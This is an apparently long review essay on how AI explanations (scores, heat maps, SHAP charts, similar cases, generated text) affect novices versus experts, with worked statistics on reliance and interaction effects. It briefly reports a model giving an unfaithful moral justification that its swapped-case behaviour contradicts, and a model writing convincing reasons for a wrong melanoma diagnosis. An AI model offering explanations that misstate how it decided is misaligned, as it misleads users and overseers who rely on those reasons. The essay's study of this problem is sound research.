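# Does One AI Explanation Serve Novices and Experts Alike?

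## AI explanations and the errors people make with them

AI systems that advise people on decisions, such as a diagnosis, a loan or the price of a car, often support their advice with a score, a colored image, a few past cases or a written reason. Researchers call this supporting material an explanation, and the field that studies it explainable AI. Every user usually sees the same explanation, but users differ greatly in how much they know about the subject, so it may lead them to different conclusions and mistakes.

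In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested lay people and doctors with AI advice on skin disease. In one case, the AI wrongly identified a mole in a photograph as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and gave a short list of reasons, including "The shape of one half does not match the other half". The mole was a dysplastic nevus, a benign growth that looks irregular.

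A lay person can look at the picture and confirm that the mole is asymmetric, as the explanation says. If they have read that asymmetry is a warning sign, they may reasonably conclude that the mole is cancer. A doctor can confirm the asymmetry too, but may also know that dysplastic moles are often asymmetric, which makes it weak evidence of cancer. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), Xu writes that an expert can evaluate an explanation against existing knowledge, while for a less experienced user the explanation may become part of the evidence. That is a reasonable guess about how the two might respond, but it would have to be tested with real lay people and doctors. A doctor who rarely sees moles could be as easy to persuade as anyone.

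### What goes into an explanation

The simplest kind of explanation is a confidence score. A model that sorts images into categories computes a number for each category and picks the highest, and the screen shows that number, for example as "92% melanoma". The user learns how strongly the model favored this answer over the others, but not why. The score is reliable only to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that about 92% of the answers scored at 92% are right, and a model's calibration can be very poor. People disagree about whether a score counts as an explanation. Xu and colleagues list it as the most basic of their four methods, while *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News article on the same work, describes that condition as one with no explanation.

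A heat map colors the parts of an image that most influenced the advice. Xu and colleagues made theirs with Grad-CAM, which measures how much each visual pattern in a late layer of the network raised the score for the chosen answer, then colors the places where the influential patterns appeared. The map shows users where these patterns are but not what they are. For example, a red patch along the edge of a mole could equally reflect a ragged border or a stray hair.

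For data in tables, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and glucose, the usual explanation is a ranking of the variables. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, distinguish two rankings that look similar on a screen. Feature contribution is how much a patient's glucose changed that patient's prediction. Feature importance is how much weight glucose carries in the model as a whole, and a variable can rank high there but hardly matter for a particular patient. Neither ranking shows what causes the outcome. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe engineers who hand over such a list believing they have given a transparent rationale, while the people who must act on it want to know how the prediction would change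 if they intervened. For example, the number of drugs a patient takes may predict a hospital stay very well, but taking the drugs away would not prevent the stay.

Similar-case explanations show users past images that resemble the new one. The model represents each image as a list of numbers, and software finds the past images whose lists are closest to the new image's. Xu and colleagues showed three such images each time, all with the same label as the AI's advice. A user who saw "melanoma" therefore also saw three melanomas, even if a harmless mole in the collection was just as similar. The examples agreed because of how they were selected, so their agreement was not independent confirmation of the advice.

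For a text explanation of the mole, Xu and colleagues gave the photograph and another model's diagnosis to GPT-4V, an early language model that could also read images, and asked it to explain that diagnosis to a lay person in short bullet points. GPT-4V looked for visible features that would support the diagnosis, whether or not that diagnosis was correct, and made no diagnosis of its own.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

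The reasons for calling the mole a melanoma were convincing, but a different model wrote them after the AI gave its advice, so they could not have shown how the AI reached it. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing or close to their own reasoning, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output.

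Plausibility therefore depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical wording may persuade a non-expert where a doctor notices flawed reasoning or an invented finding, and they criticize the usual evaluations for ignoring raters' expertise. Faithfulness is a fact about the model and doesn't change with the reader. Neither property guarantees that the advice is right. A faithful explanation of a wrong diagnosis exposes the bad reasoning, which is very useful to readers who can recognize it but perhaps useless to others.

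Measuring faithfulness is hard because nobody can observe the decision process directly. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes one common test, which removes the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and checks how much the output changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that this test suits language models poorly, because a model may use prior knowledge to keep rating the mood of a text even after every emotional word is removed. Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same explanations, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

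The strongest evidence in favor of text explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model judges, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then guesses how the first will judge a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation is faithful, it should improve the guess. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

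(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised correct guesses from 70% to 79%, they would remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the figures ran from 11% to 37%. Explanations from the model that had made the decision also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five guessing models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men, citing the principle of not actively intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes of the pedestrians, it swerved into the men despite that principle.

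So a model's explanations of its own decisions are informative, though a minority fail badly. It is less clear how much of that information a person would take in, since the guessers were language models. The text about the mole also lacked the advantage that Mayne and colleagues measured, because GPT-4V had taken no part in the decision.

### Two ways of being wrong

A person who receives advice can follow it when it is wrong, which is over-reliance, or reject it when it is right, which is under-reliance. Each is a rate with its own denominator:

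- Over-reliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice
- Under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Suppose two people each make 100 yes-or-no decisions with help from the same AI, which is right 80 times and wrong 20 times. (The numbers are invented.)

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 76 | 64 |
| Right advice rejected (of 80) | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 16 | 4 |
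| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 4 | 16 |
| **Correct decisions** | **80** | **80** |
| Under-reliance | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% | 16 ÷ 80 = 20% |
| Over-reliance | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% |

Users A and B have the same accuracy, with 80 correct decisions each. But A accepts four out of five of the AI's wrong answers, while B rejects most of the wrong answers and also a fifth of the correct ones. An explanation that only made people trust the AI more would help B and harm A. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports a similar contrast between strong teams, which under-relied on the AI, and weak teams, which over-relied on it.

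An explanation can also reduce one error while increasing the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people followed correct advice more often when the explanation included examples than when it only pointed to features, but they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. These two effects can offset each other in a measure of accuracy, which is still the most common measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 16 reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance.

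Raees and Papangelis also found that researchers use the same terms for different calculations. Some look only at the final decision, as the table does. Others record a first decision before the advice appears, and count over-reliance only when a user who began with the right answer switches to the wrong one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this second definition. Suppose that in 10 of User A's 20 cases of wrong advice, A had already chosen the same wrong answer alone, and that in the other 10, A began with the right answer but switched in 6. A's over-reliance would be 80% (16 of 20) by final decisions and 60% (6 of 10) by switches. The choice of definition matters when comparing novices with experts because novices start out wrong more often, and the first method counts those errors as over-reliance even when the AI did not change their minds.

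### The comparison the question needs

To test whether an explanation affects novices and experts differently, an experimenter must give both groups the same task, cases, and explanations. Within each group, the experimenter randomly assigns people to see the AI's advice with or without its explanation. Some of the advice must be right and some wrong, in the same proportion for everyone.

Leaving out any of this makes the inference unreliable. If the only baseline is people working without AI, the effect of the explanation can't be separated from the effect of the advice. If the baseline already shows a confidence score, the experiment measures what a heat map adds to that score. If the groups do different tasks, the tasks may account for the difference. Xu and colleagues, for example, gave lay people a choice between two answers and doctors an open-ended diagnosis, and they acknowledge that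 the two experiments are not directly comparable. Even the ideal experiment could show that the groups differ without showing that knowledge is the reason, because researchers can randomly assign explanations but not expertise, and experts may also be older or more motivated.

The quantity to test is the interaction, the difference between the explanation's effect on novices and its effect on experts. For example, if the explanation raises over-reliance from 50% to 65% among novices and from 30% to 38% among experts, its effects are 15 and 8 percentage points, and the interaction is 7 points.

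Many readers would skip that subtraction and check whether each effect is statistically significant. Suppose each effect has a standard error, the usual measure of its uncertainty, of 6 points. The novices' 15-point effect then has a p-value of about .01, and the experts' 8-point effect has a p-value of about .18. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least this large if there were no true effect, and the customary threshold for significance is .05.) These two p-values don't show that the explanation misleads novices but not experts. The uncertainties of the two effects combine, so the 7-point difference between them has a standard error of about 8.5 points and a p-value of about .41. The data are compatible with an explanation that misleads both groups equally.

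*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example, though it compares right with wrong advice rather than two groups of people. The researchers asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice that was right three times in four. Text explanations raised the rate of following right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = .007). The rate of following wrong advice went from 60.0% to 62.3% (p = .515). A direct test of the difference between these two effects gave a p-value of around .4, so Mishra and colleagues rightly do not conclude that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, even though only the first effect was statistically significant. Wrong advice made up only a quarter of the decisions, so its effect had a wider margin of error.

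The opposite mistake is to take a non-significant interaction as proof that novices and experts respond alike. With two equal groups, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the overall effect, so detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect takes four times as many people. Mishra and colleagues calculate that their sample could reliably detect an overall effect of 3.7 percentage points on accuracy. The effect would therefore have to differ by about 7.4 points between two equal halves of that sample to be detected as reliably.

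Whether an explanation affects novices and experts differently also depends on the scale used. If it raises over-reliance from 50% to 65% among novices and from 5% to 9% among experts, the effects are 15 and 4 percentage points, which looks like a large interaction. In odds, the scale that many statistical models use, both groups increase by a factor of nearly 1.9 and the interaction almost disappears. Both answers are valid. A hospital counting missed errors probably cares about percentage points, while someone asking whether the explanation is equally persuasive to both groups might prefer odds.

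Whatever the scale, researchers have to test wrong advice and right advice separately, because Users A and B would have the same overall accuracy. Few experiments come close to this design. In 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay users or crowd workers, and Mishra and colleagues deliberately excluded car dealers and professional appraisers.

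## What makes a user a novice or an expert

Researchers call very different people experts. In Xu and colleagues' skin experiments, the experts were doctors. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), they were twelve data scientists aged 23 to 30, half of whom had 15 months of job experience or less. Both uses are defensible, but a doctor's advantage over a lay person isn't the same as a data scientist's advantage over a student. If a study finds that explanations mislead novices more than experts, readers need to know what those experts had more of before they can apply the result elsewhere.

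### Four kinds of expertise

Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject, such as skin disease. Practical experience is time spent doing the work. Skill at the task is how accurately someone makes the decision without help. AI knowledge is an understanding of how models work, how they fail and how to read their explanations. People who have a lot of one often have a lot of the others, so studies tend to merge them, but a person can have a lot of any one and little of another.

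A technician who has replaced ball bearings for twenty years has practical experience and may recognize a failing one by its sound, but may not know why a crack in the outer ring makes the machine vibrate at a particular frequency. A new engineering graduate has domain expertise and may be able to calculate that frequency without ever having heard a damaged bearing. If an AI supports its diagnosis by pointing to a peak in the vibration data, the graduate can check whether a crack would cause a peak at that frequency, while the technician can check whether the machine sounds broken.

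Domain expertise doesn't guarantee skill at the task. An emergency doctor knows a great deal about lungs but usually reads chest X-rays less accurately than a radiologist. The doctor may understand every word of a text explanation and still be unable to tell whether the shadow it describes is there. Practice doesn't guarantee skill either. A loan officer can spend twenty years approving and refusing loans without getting much better at it, because nobody finds out whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

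AI knowledge is the easiest to confuse with other kinds of knowledge, because people who have it sound like experts on anything an AI does. A data scientist judging a medical model may notice that its developers tested it on patients from its training data, but miss that one of its most influential variables is a drug doctors prescribe only after making the diagnosis. A dermatologist who is excellent at telling moles apart may think the red part of a heat map marks diseased skin, when it marks whatever influenced the model.

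The hardest user to classify is probably a nurse who has worked for years with the same alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The nurse may know that the alarm often goes off wrongly after surgery, but not how it works. It is unclear whether that counts as knowledge of AI or just practical experience. The nurse might still dismiss false alarms more reliably than a machine-learning researcher who had never seen the system in use.

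The kind of expertise that matters most depends on the explanation. A user needs domain expertise to judge whether asymmetry is good evidence of melanoma, but some AI knowledge before they can read a chart of feature contributions. Ziadeh and Knoche distinguish between knowledge of the domain, data analysis and AI, and conclude that the groups also want different things. Domain experts have less use for an explanation of a single recommendation, because they can often decide from the raw data, and they care more about how the model works overall. AI experts ask how developers trained and tested the model. Domain novices want explanations of the subject's concepts, which domain experts would rather skip.

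An earlier study by Ehsan and others compared people with and without a background in AI. According to VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021), the researchers argued that this background affects what people think it means to explain something, and that people may find explanatory value where the designers intended none. The study is a warning that people who know about AI can still rely on its explanations too much. It is much less informative about doctors, whose expertise is in medicine.

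### How 23 data scientists used the same charts

Naqvi and colleagues gave 12 experts and 11 novices a code notebook containing Titanic passenger records, a model that predicted who had survived, and charts made with SHAP, a popular tool for calculating feature contributions. Participants explored the notebook while thinking aloud, answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, and then discussed what they had done. Sessions averaged a little over an hour.

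Novices and experts both spent about a third of the session on the SHAP charts, but used them differently. Experts tended to start with the data and form hypotheses, such as whether a passenger's cabin was related to their class. They studied one chart of each kind, skimmed the rest, and often wrote their own code to check a result. Novices tended to start with the charts and use them to explain the data. They read the charts closely, went back to them before answering, and mostly assumed they were correct.

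One novice, P6, misread or misremembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive the Titanic, and then used this mistake to confirm an individual prediction. Women in fact survived far more often, as another novice correctly read from a chart. A little knowledge of the history would have been enough to catch the mistake, without any knowledge of SHAP.

The experts also made mistakes. Several saw signs that the model had overfitted to a few unusual passengers, and distrusted SHAP as a result. The fault lay in the data or the model, and SHAP had helped to reveal it, but only two experts made that distinction. Others set SHAP aside because they couldn't work out how it calculated its values. One wanted to know whether a value of -0.86 was a slope, as in a linear equation.

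Novices preferred simple bar charts and found denser charts cluttered or confusing. Experts also complained about the dense charts but still preferred them, because these gave them more room to draw their own conclusions.

On the ten questions, novices averaged 80.9% and experts 74.2%. The difference is two-thirds of one question, and with groups this small its standard error is about 7 percentage points, so either group could be the better one. Many of the questions also tested how well people could read SHAP charts, which favored the novices because they tended to study the charts closely. Naqvi and colleagues plausibly attribute the scores more to differences in style than in ability, but the experiment can't separate style from ability.

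Naqvi and colleagues say that novices risk over-relying on SHAP and that experts under-use it. They are describing how people worked, whereas "over-reliance" has so far meant an error rate in this report. Nobody worked without SHAP, and the researchers did not count how often each group followed wrong advice, so we can't tell from the interviews whether the charts misled novices more than experts.

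Interviews can reveal reasons that a record of accepted and rejected advice would miss. Such a record would show that an expert ignored SHAP, but not that the expert was wondering about a slope. However, interviews are a poor way to measure how common a reason is. Two of twelve experts separated SHAP's faults from the model's. Even if the twelve had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%, and they weren't random, since many such volunteers come through newsletters, professional groups and personal contacts. Naqvi and colleagues stopped recruiting when they judged that further sessions were adding little, which is some evidence that they found the main patterns but doesn't show how common those patterns are.

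Thinking aloud may also have changed the behavior being studied. Novices who at first misread the dense charts became more accurate during the session, and Naqvi and colleagues suggest that talking through their reasoning helped. Novices working silently might do worse.

### Where to draw the line

Naqvi and colleagues had unusual trouble telling novices from experts. They first advertised on public forums and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. In the interviews, most of these people knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the session. A self-rating questionnaire did not help, because almost everyone rated themselves highly. The researchers discarded this round and recruited again through narrower channels.

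In the second round, they set the cutoff between novices and experts at 67% on the test, then moved people whose account of their work in a preliminary interview didn't match their score. They describe such moves as rare, but in their list of participants, seven of the eleven novices scored above the cutoff and one of the twelve experts scored below it. That expert, P14, scored 45% but had four years of job experience and worked as a data analyst. P22, a novice, scored 94%, had over three years of experience and gave a higher self-rating than P14.

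The same list shows what other dividing lines would have done to the groups. (The cutoffs in the last three rows are illustrative.)

| Dividing line | Experts | Novices | People who change group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naqvi and colleagues' final grouping | 12 | 11 | – |
| Test score of at least 67% | 18 | 5 | 8 |
| Self-rated machine-learning knowledge of at least 5 out of 7 | 18 | 5 | 6 |
| At least two years of job experience | 7 | 16 | 11 |
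| Job title of data scientist, data analyst or AI researcher | 10 | 13 | 4 |

The test and the self-rating each classify 18 people as experts and 5 as novices, but only one person is a novice on both. A study that used the test and another that used the self-rating would therefore have groups of the same size but mostly different novices.

Swapping the labels of just two people could reverse the novices' small lead. Suppose, with invented scores, that P22 answered all ten questions correctly and P14 answered five. If they exchanged labels, the experts would average 78% and the novices 76%.

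The researchers may still have been right to overrule the test. Its 31 questions cover subjects such as recognizing AI, ethics and data literacy, so it measures AI knowledge more than the ability to analyze data. The first round also showed how easily people can score well without understanding. But judging people by interview can make the findings circular. If interviewers are more likely to classify people as experts for describing their work in terms of goals and hypotheses, the study will find that experts describe their work that way. The researchers made these judgments before the Titanic task began, so what people did during the task is better evidence than how they talked about their usual work.

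A more detailed questionnaire doesn't necessarily solve this. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) asks professionals for four ratings in each of seven data-science skills: years of experience, how often they use the skill without AI, how often they use it with AI, and how confident they are. The 28 answers are highly consistent, with a reliability of 0.97 out of 1. But this shows only that people who give high answers to some questions give high answers to the rest, and the reliability would be just as high if confident people exaggerated consistently. The total also counts frequent AI use toward domain expertise, though the two are especially important to separate in a study of AI advice.

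Expertise is also measured relative to the sample. An expert scores at least 0.31 above average on a standardized scale, so the same person could be an expert in one study and a novice in another with stronger participants. Averaging a person's skills into one score can also hide their strengths. Data scientists in the study had fairly broad skills, while people in other roles were stronger in particular areas. Someone excellent at charts and weak at statistics might get a middling score, though they would be an expert for an explanation that relies on charts and a novice for one that relies on statistics.

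Even random errors in sorting people have a predictable effect, which is to shrink the interaction. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an explanation raises over-reliance by 15 percentage points among true novices and by 8 among true experts. If a fifth of each group carries the wrong label, the measured effects are:

- "Novices": 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 8 = 13.6 points
- "Experts": 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 15 = 9.4 points

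The interaction falls from 7 points to 4.2, and detecting it as reliably takes nearly three times as many people. More generally, mislabeling multiplies the interaction by 1 − a − b, where a and b are the mislabeled shares of the two groups. A study that finds no difference between novices and experts may therefore have sorted them badly.

Ziadeh and Knoche recommend that studies report users' domain, data-analysis and AI expertise separately. Most studies that report expertise rely on self-ratings, so they also ask for more objective indicators, such as education, years of experience, role and certifications. They want researchers to repeat existing studies with different groups of users. By their count, only 12 of 41 papers tested a system with the domain experts it was meant for.

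They also suspect that motivation explains some of the differences between studies. The four studies in their review that found no tendency to accept AI advice automatically all gave domain experts tasks that fitted their work. Many of the studies that did find this tendency used paid crowd workers with no stake in the decision. Comparisons of crowd workers with professionals may therefore reflect differences in motivation as well as knowledge.

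Separate reporting would be a clear improvement, but the objective indicators on the list mostly measure practical experience and credentials. They would make the loan officer with twenty years of unchecked decisions look like an expert. Studies of AI advice would be better with an added short test of the task itself, done without AI, because that shows directly who can manage without the advice.

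Such a test needs its own cases and a control group. Suppose everyone has a true accuracy of 60%. On a ten-question test, some people will get eight or more right by luck, then average six on the next ten questions. If those ten came with AI explanations, the explanations would seem to have harmed these "experts" and helped the "novices" who first scored four or fewer. A control group that never sees explanations would show that the explanations didn't cause these changes, because its lucky scorers would also drop back to an average of six.

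Researchers can also vary the material instead of sorting people, for example by using familiar and unfamiliar numerals. This lets them assign familiarity at random, though being able to read a numeral is very different from having a doctor's knowledge of skin disease.

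## Whether novices and experts understand the same explanation differently

A person may understand an explanation, like it, or make a good decision with it. Researchers who measure these outcomes separately often find one without the others. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes a scheme by Chromik and Schuessler that similarly sorts evaluations of explanations by whether they measure satisfaction, comprehension, or how well the person and the AI perform as a team.

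Researchers can easily measure how much people like an explanation by asking them to rate their satisfaction or trust, but measuring understanding requires a test with right answers. According to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, the most common test is forward simulation, in which people see a new case and guess what the AI will predict. Other tests ask people to pick out the features that mattered most to a prediction, or to find the model's mistakes. Many studies just ask people how well they understood, but people can be wrong about that, so these ratings are better treated as another measure of liking.

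Understanding an explanation doesn't guarantee a good decision. The lay person looking at the mole could understand the explanation and still be misled by it. The survey describes an experiment on apartment prices in which people who could see how the model worked were worse at catching its mistakes, possibly because they had too much to take in. Understanding doesn't guarantee trust either. In a study of university admissions by Cheng and others, an interactive display improved people's understanding of the algorithm, but explaining the algorithm didn't make them trust it more.

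### Charts and text

An often-cited 2021 study by Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert compared chart and text explanations of an AI's predictions of how long people would spend reading a magazine article. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* describes the less expert participants as AI novices, so the study divided people more by their knowledge of AI than by their knowledge of magazines. Participants identified the important features as a test of their understanding and rated how easy each format was to use.

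Experts understood both the text and the charts better than lay people did. Lay people preferred the charts but did significantly worse with them than with the text, so designers who relied on lay people's preferences would have chosen the format those people understood less well.

A chart could mislead someone who has no trouble reading the numbers. Suppose a chart of feature contributions has a bar of +40 seconds next to "number of photographs". The bar compares this article's prediction with the model's average prediction. It doesn't mean that each photograph adds 40 seconds. Readers have to know this already to interpret the chart correctly, but a written explanation can tell them.

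In a second round, Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert combined the two formats. Lay people understood the combined version significantly better than the charts alone, and didn't find it harder to use. This is good evidence that adding text to the charts helped lay people. It is much weaker evidence that the combination is better than text alone, because lay people had already done better with text than with charts, so the text could account for the whole improvement.

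*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations* (2025), a later study, did find a benefit from combining words and visuals. It tested explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probabilities of different events depend on each other. People did better on some types of question with the combination than with either alone.

A combined version can only help people who read both parts. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added AI-written explanations to explanatory charts and recorded how long people spent on each page. In the main sample of 128 people, the median time rose from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds, hardly enough extra time to read another paragraph. In a second sample of 63 people, the median rose by between 80% and 158%, depending on the scenario. These times are only a rough guide to reading time because they include entering ratings, but the second group probably read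 the added text much more carefully.

Whether lay people do worse with charts in general is less clear. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) found nearly the opposite of the 2021 result: experts understood text better than graphs, while non-experts showed no clear difference. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested explanations of recommendations made to groups. Compared with no explanation, neither text nor text with a graph significantly changed how well people understood the system when tested (p = .23) or how well they felt they understood it (p = .10).

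*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found that whether experienced or inexperienced users scored higher depended on the tool. With SHAP charts, people with more years of machine learning experience tended to score higher. With LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to slightly altered versions of the case, people with little experience outscored those with more. The experienced and confident users often answered the LIME questions quickly and scored lower than people who took longer, so they may have been careless rather than confused.

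*Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) reports the result that agrees best with the 2021 study. People tried to predict an AI agent's decisions using text, a program, or a decision tree, which is a diagram of successive questions leading to a decision. The more computer science experience they had, the worse the text worked for them relative to the tree and the program. This interaction between expertise and format is stronger evidence than experts scoring higher with every format would be. Whether people said they preferred visual or verbal learning made no significant difference.

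One explanation for these results is that people read a format well if they have used similar ones. Programmers have seen many decision trees, and data scientists have seen many bar charts. If that is right, much of the experts' advantage in these studies is skill at reading technical displays, which an experienced doctor or magazine editor may not have. But the LIME result doesn't fit this explanation, nor does the finding that experts understood text better than graphs.

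### Familiar and unfamiliar numerals

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, gave the same participants a familiar task and an unfamiliar one, so that they did not have to compare different people. They showed 96 native English speakers from the US, UK and Ireland an AI's readings of handwritten numerals. One set used ordinary Arabic numerals and the other used the numerals of Kannada, a language of southern India. The order of the two sets varied between participants.

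Before each set, participants saw a typical image of each numeral with its label. Then they judged 21 of the AI's answers, 12 right and 9 wrong. Each answer came with a similar-case explanation, which showed the three most similar numerals from the AI's training data. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the answer was correct, and how helpful the examples were.

| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
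|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people identified as right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that people identified as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of examples for right answers | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of examples for wrong answers | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Average time on right answers | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Average time on wrong answers | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

Unfamiliarity made people a little worse at recognizing right answers and much worse at catching wrong ones. The true figures may be slightly worse than those in the table. With 96 people judging 12 right answers in each set, there should be 1,152 ratings, but Ford and Keane calculate the 90% from 1,097. The missing 55 are presumably ratings of 3, the middle of the scale. If they left these out for wrong answers too, then people who didn't choose 3 for a wrong Kannada answer accepted it 57% of the time.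 Random guessing would have caught more of the mistakes, although it would also have rejected half of the right answers.

People spent about as long on the AI's mistakes in Kannada as on its mistakes in Arabic numerals, so they don't seem to have missed the Kannada ones because they rushed. They also reported about the same trust in the system after each set, which is surprising because they had noticed far more of its mistakes with Arabic numerals.

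People's helpfulness ratings are also a poor guide to their performance. For wrong answers, people gave slightly higher ratings on average for Kannada than for Arabic numerals, even though they caught far fewer mistakes in Kannada. Ford and Keane suggest that people may rate examples as helpful simply because they can easily see that the answer is right. That would explain why people gave the highest ratings for right answers in Arabic numerals, which hardly anyone needed help with.

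Ford and Keane conclude that the examples helped people judge right answers in Kannada but didn't help them catch wrong ones. The experiment can't confirm this, because it didn't test anyone without the examples. It does show that people less familiar with the material miss more mistakes when given the same explanation, but they would probably also miss more with no explanation.

An earlier study by Kenny and others did include people who saw no examples, but only with Arabic numerals. Ford and Keane report that the examples made people judge the AI's mistakes less harshly, though people still recognized them as mistakes. The examples had no such effect on judgments of right answers. Neither experiment tested whether the effect is more harmful with Kannada numerals, but it could be, because people's average rating of a wrong answer there was already 3.15, just above the middle of the scale.

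The two scripts may also differ in difficulty. Ford and Keane matched the images on a measure of visual similarity, but some Kannada numerals could still be harder to tell apart, even for people who grew up with them. A group of Kannada readers would have settled this. If they had caught about 77% of the mistakes in both sets, familiarity would be the likely reason for the gap.

### Whether ratings predict performance

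Lay people tend to become less confident in their understanding when they are tested on it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, showed SHAP explanations in a spreadsheet-like display to non-technical users, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 crowd workers online. The participants tried to work out how the model behaved in general from explanations of individual predictions, and they felt they understood it less well after answering questions about it.

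Experts can be overconfident too. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* cites a study by Kaur and others in which explanations led data scientists to believe wrongly that a model was ready for use. In the Titanic study by Naqvi and colleagues, experts got about a quarter of the questions wrong and novices about a fifth, but experts rated their confidence in their answers at 6.1 out of 7 and novices at 5.95.

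Novices may still be more easily satisfied than experts. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), 10 novices and 10 machine-learning experts used DashAI, a program for training models without writing code, to generate SHAP charts and two other kinds of explanation. They then rated the explanations on eight qualities, such as usefulness and completeness. Novices were more positive overall, while experts more often found the explanations incomplete or not detailed enough.

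The difference had a p-value of .082, from an analysis that recorded only whether each person's average rating was above or below the median. With groups this small, one or two people can change the p-value a lot. For example, a simple analysis of this kind gives a p-value of about .08 if seven novices and three experts are above the median, about .37 if six and four are, and about .01 if eight and two are.

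Abarca and colleagues also report that between 80% and 100% of participants completed each task with the explanations, but these figures combine novices and experts, so it's unclear whether the more satisfied group was also more successful. They say the explanations improved confidence in the system, but every participant saw explanations, so there was nothing to compare that confidence with. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf in which explanations increased trust among domain experts but not among non-experts. Novices therefore don't always respond more favorably than experts, at least when expertise means knowledge of the subject.

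Ul Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026), in *Visual or Textual*, found little sign that expertise affects which format people like. They asked 54 people to try a system that recommends videos and articles to students and explained its recommendations once visually and once in text. People trusted the visual version more and were more satisfied with it, largely regardless of their technical expertise, which they rated themselves in two questions. Both versions contained the same information, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But the text version listed similarity percentages for one key phrase after another, while the visual version had an interactive word cloud and colored bars, so a well-written paragraph might have been more popular than the text they tested.

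Ul Ain and colleagues say that the visual version fosters appropriate trust, but their questionnaire measured how much people trusted the system, not whether that trust was appropriate. They also did not test understanding. Their result fits the lay people's preference for charts in 2021, but it does not show whether the charts misled anyone.

In health care, Szymanski, Conati and colleagues tested an app that recommends exercises and advice to people with chronic pain. *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2023) reports that the 262 participants, all lay users, also strongly preferred a combined explanation, with both text and a chart, but rated it higher than a single format only on usefulness. A later journal article, *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2026), also describes a study with 262 participants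 but reports significant improvements in trust, transparency, persuasiveness and satisfaction as well. The two accounts are difficult to reconcile. In the 2023 design, everyone saw a single format before the combined one, so some of any improvement could come from getting used to the app.

In both accounts, people who enjoy effortful thinking viewed the single formats more favorably. Format preference can therefore depend on personality as well as expertise.

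The mere presence of an explanation may also affect ratings. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* cites a study by Lai and others in which even random highlighting increased people's trust in the AI. Comparing trust with and without that highlighting would have made it look like a good explanation.

The 2021 finding that people can prefer a format they understand less well hasn't been overturned, mostly because newer studies of ratings haven't tested it. A test would require collecting ratings and comprehension scores from the same people and reporting the results separately for novices and experts.

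They would also need to distinguish whether people who like an explanation understand it better than people who don't from whether people better understand the format they prefer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lay people who like a chart score 65% on questions about it and those who dislike it score 45%. Ratings would then be a useful sign of who has understood the chart. But if the same people would average 75% with text, it would be a mistake to give them the chart, even if they all asked for it.

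## Lay people and doctors given the same kinds of explanation for skin disease

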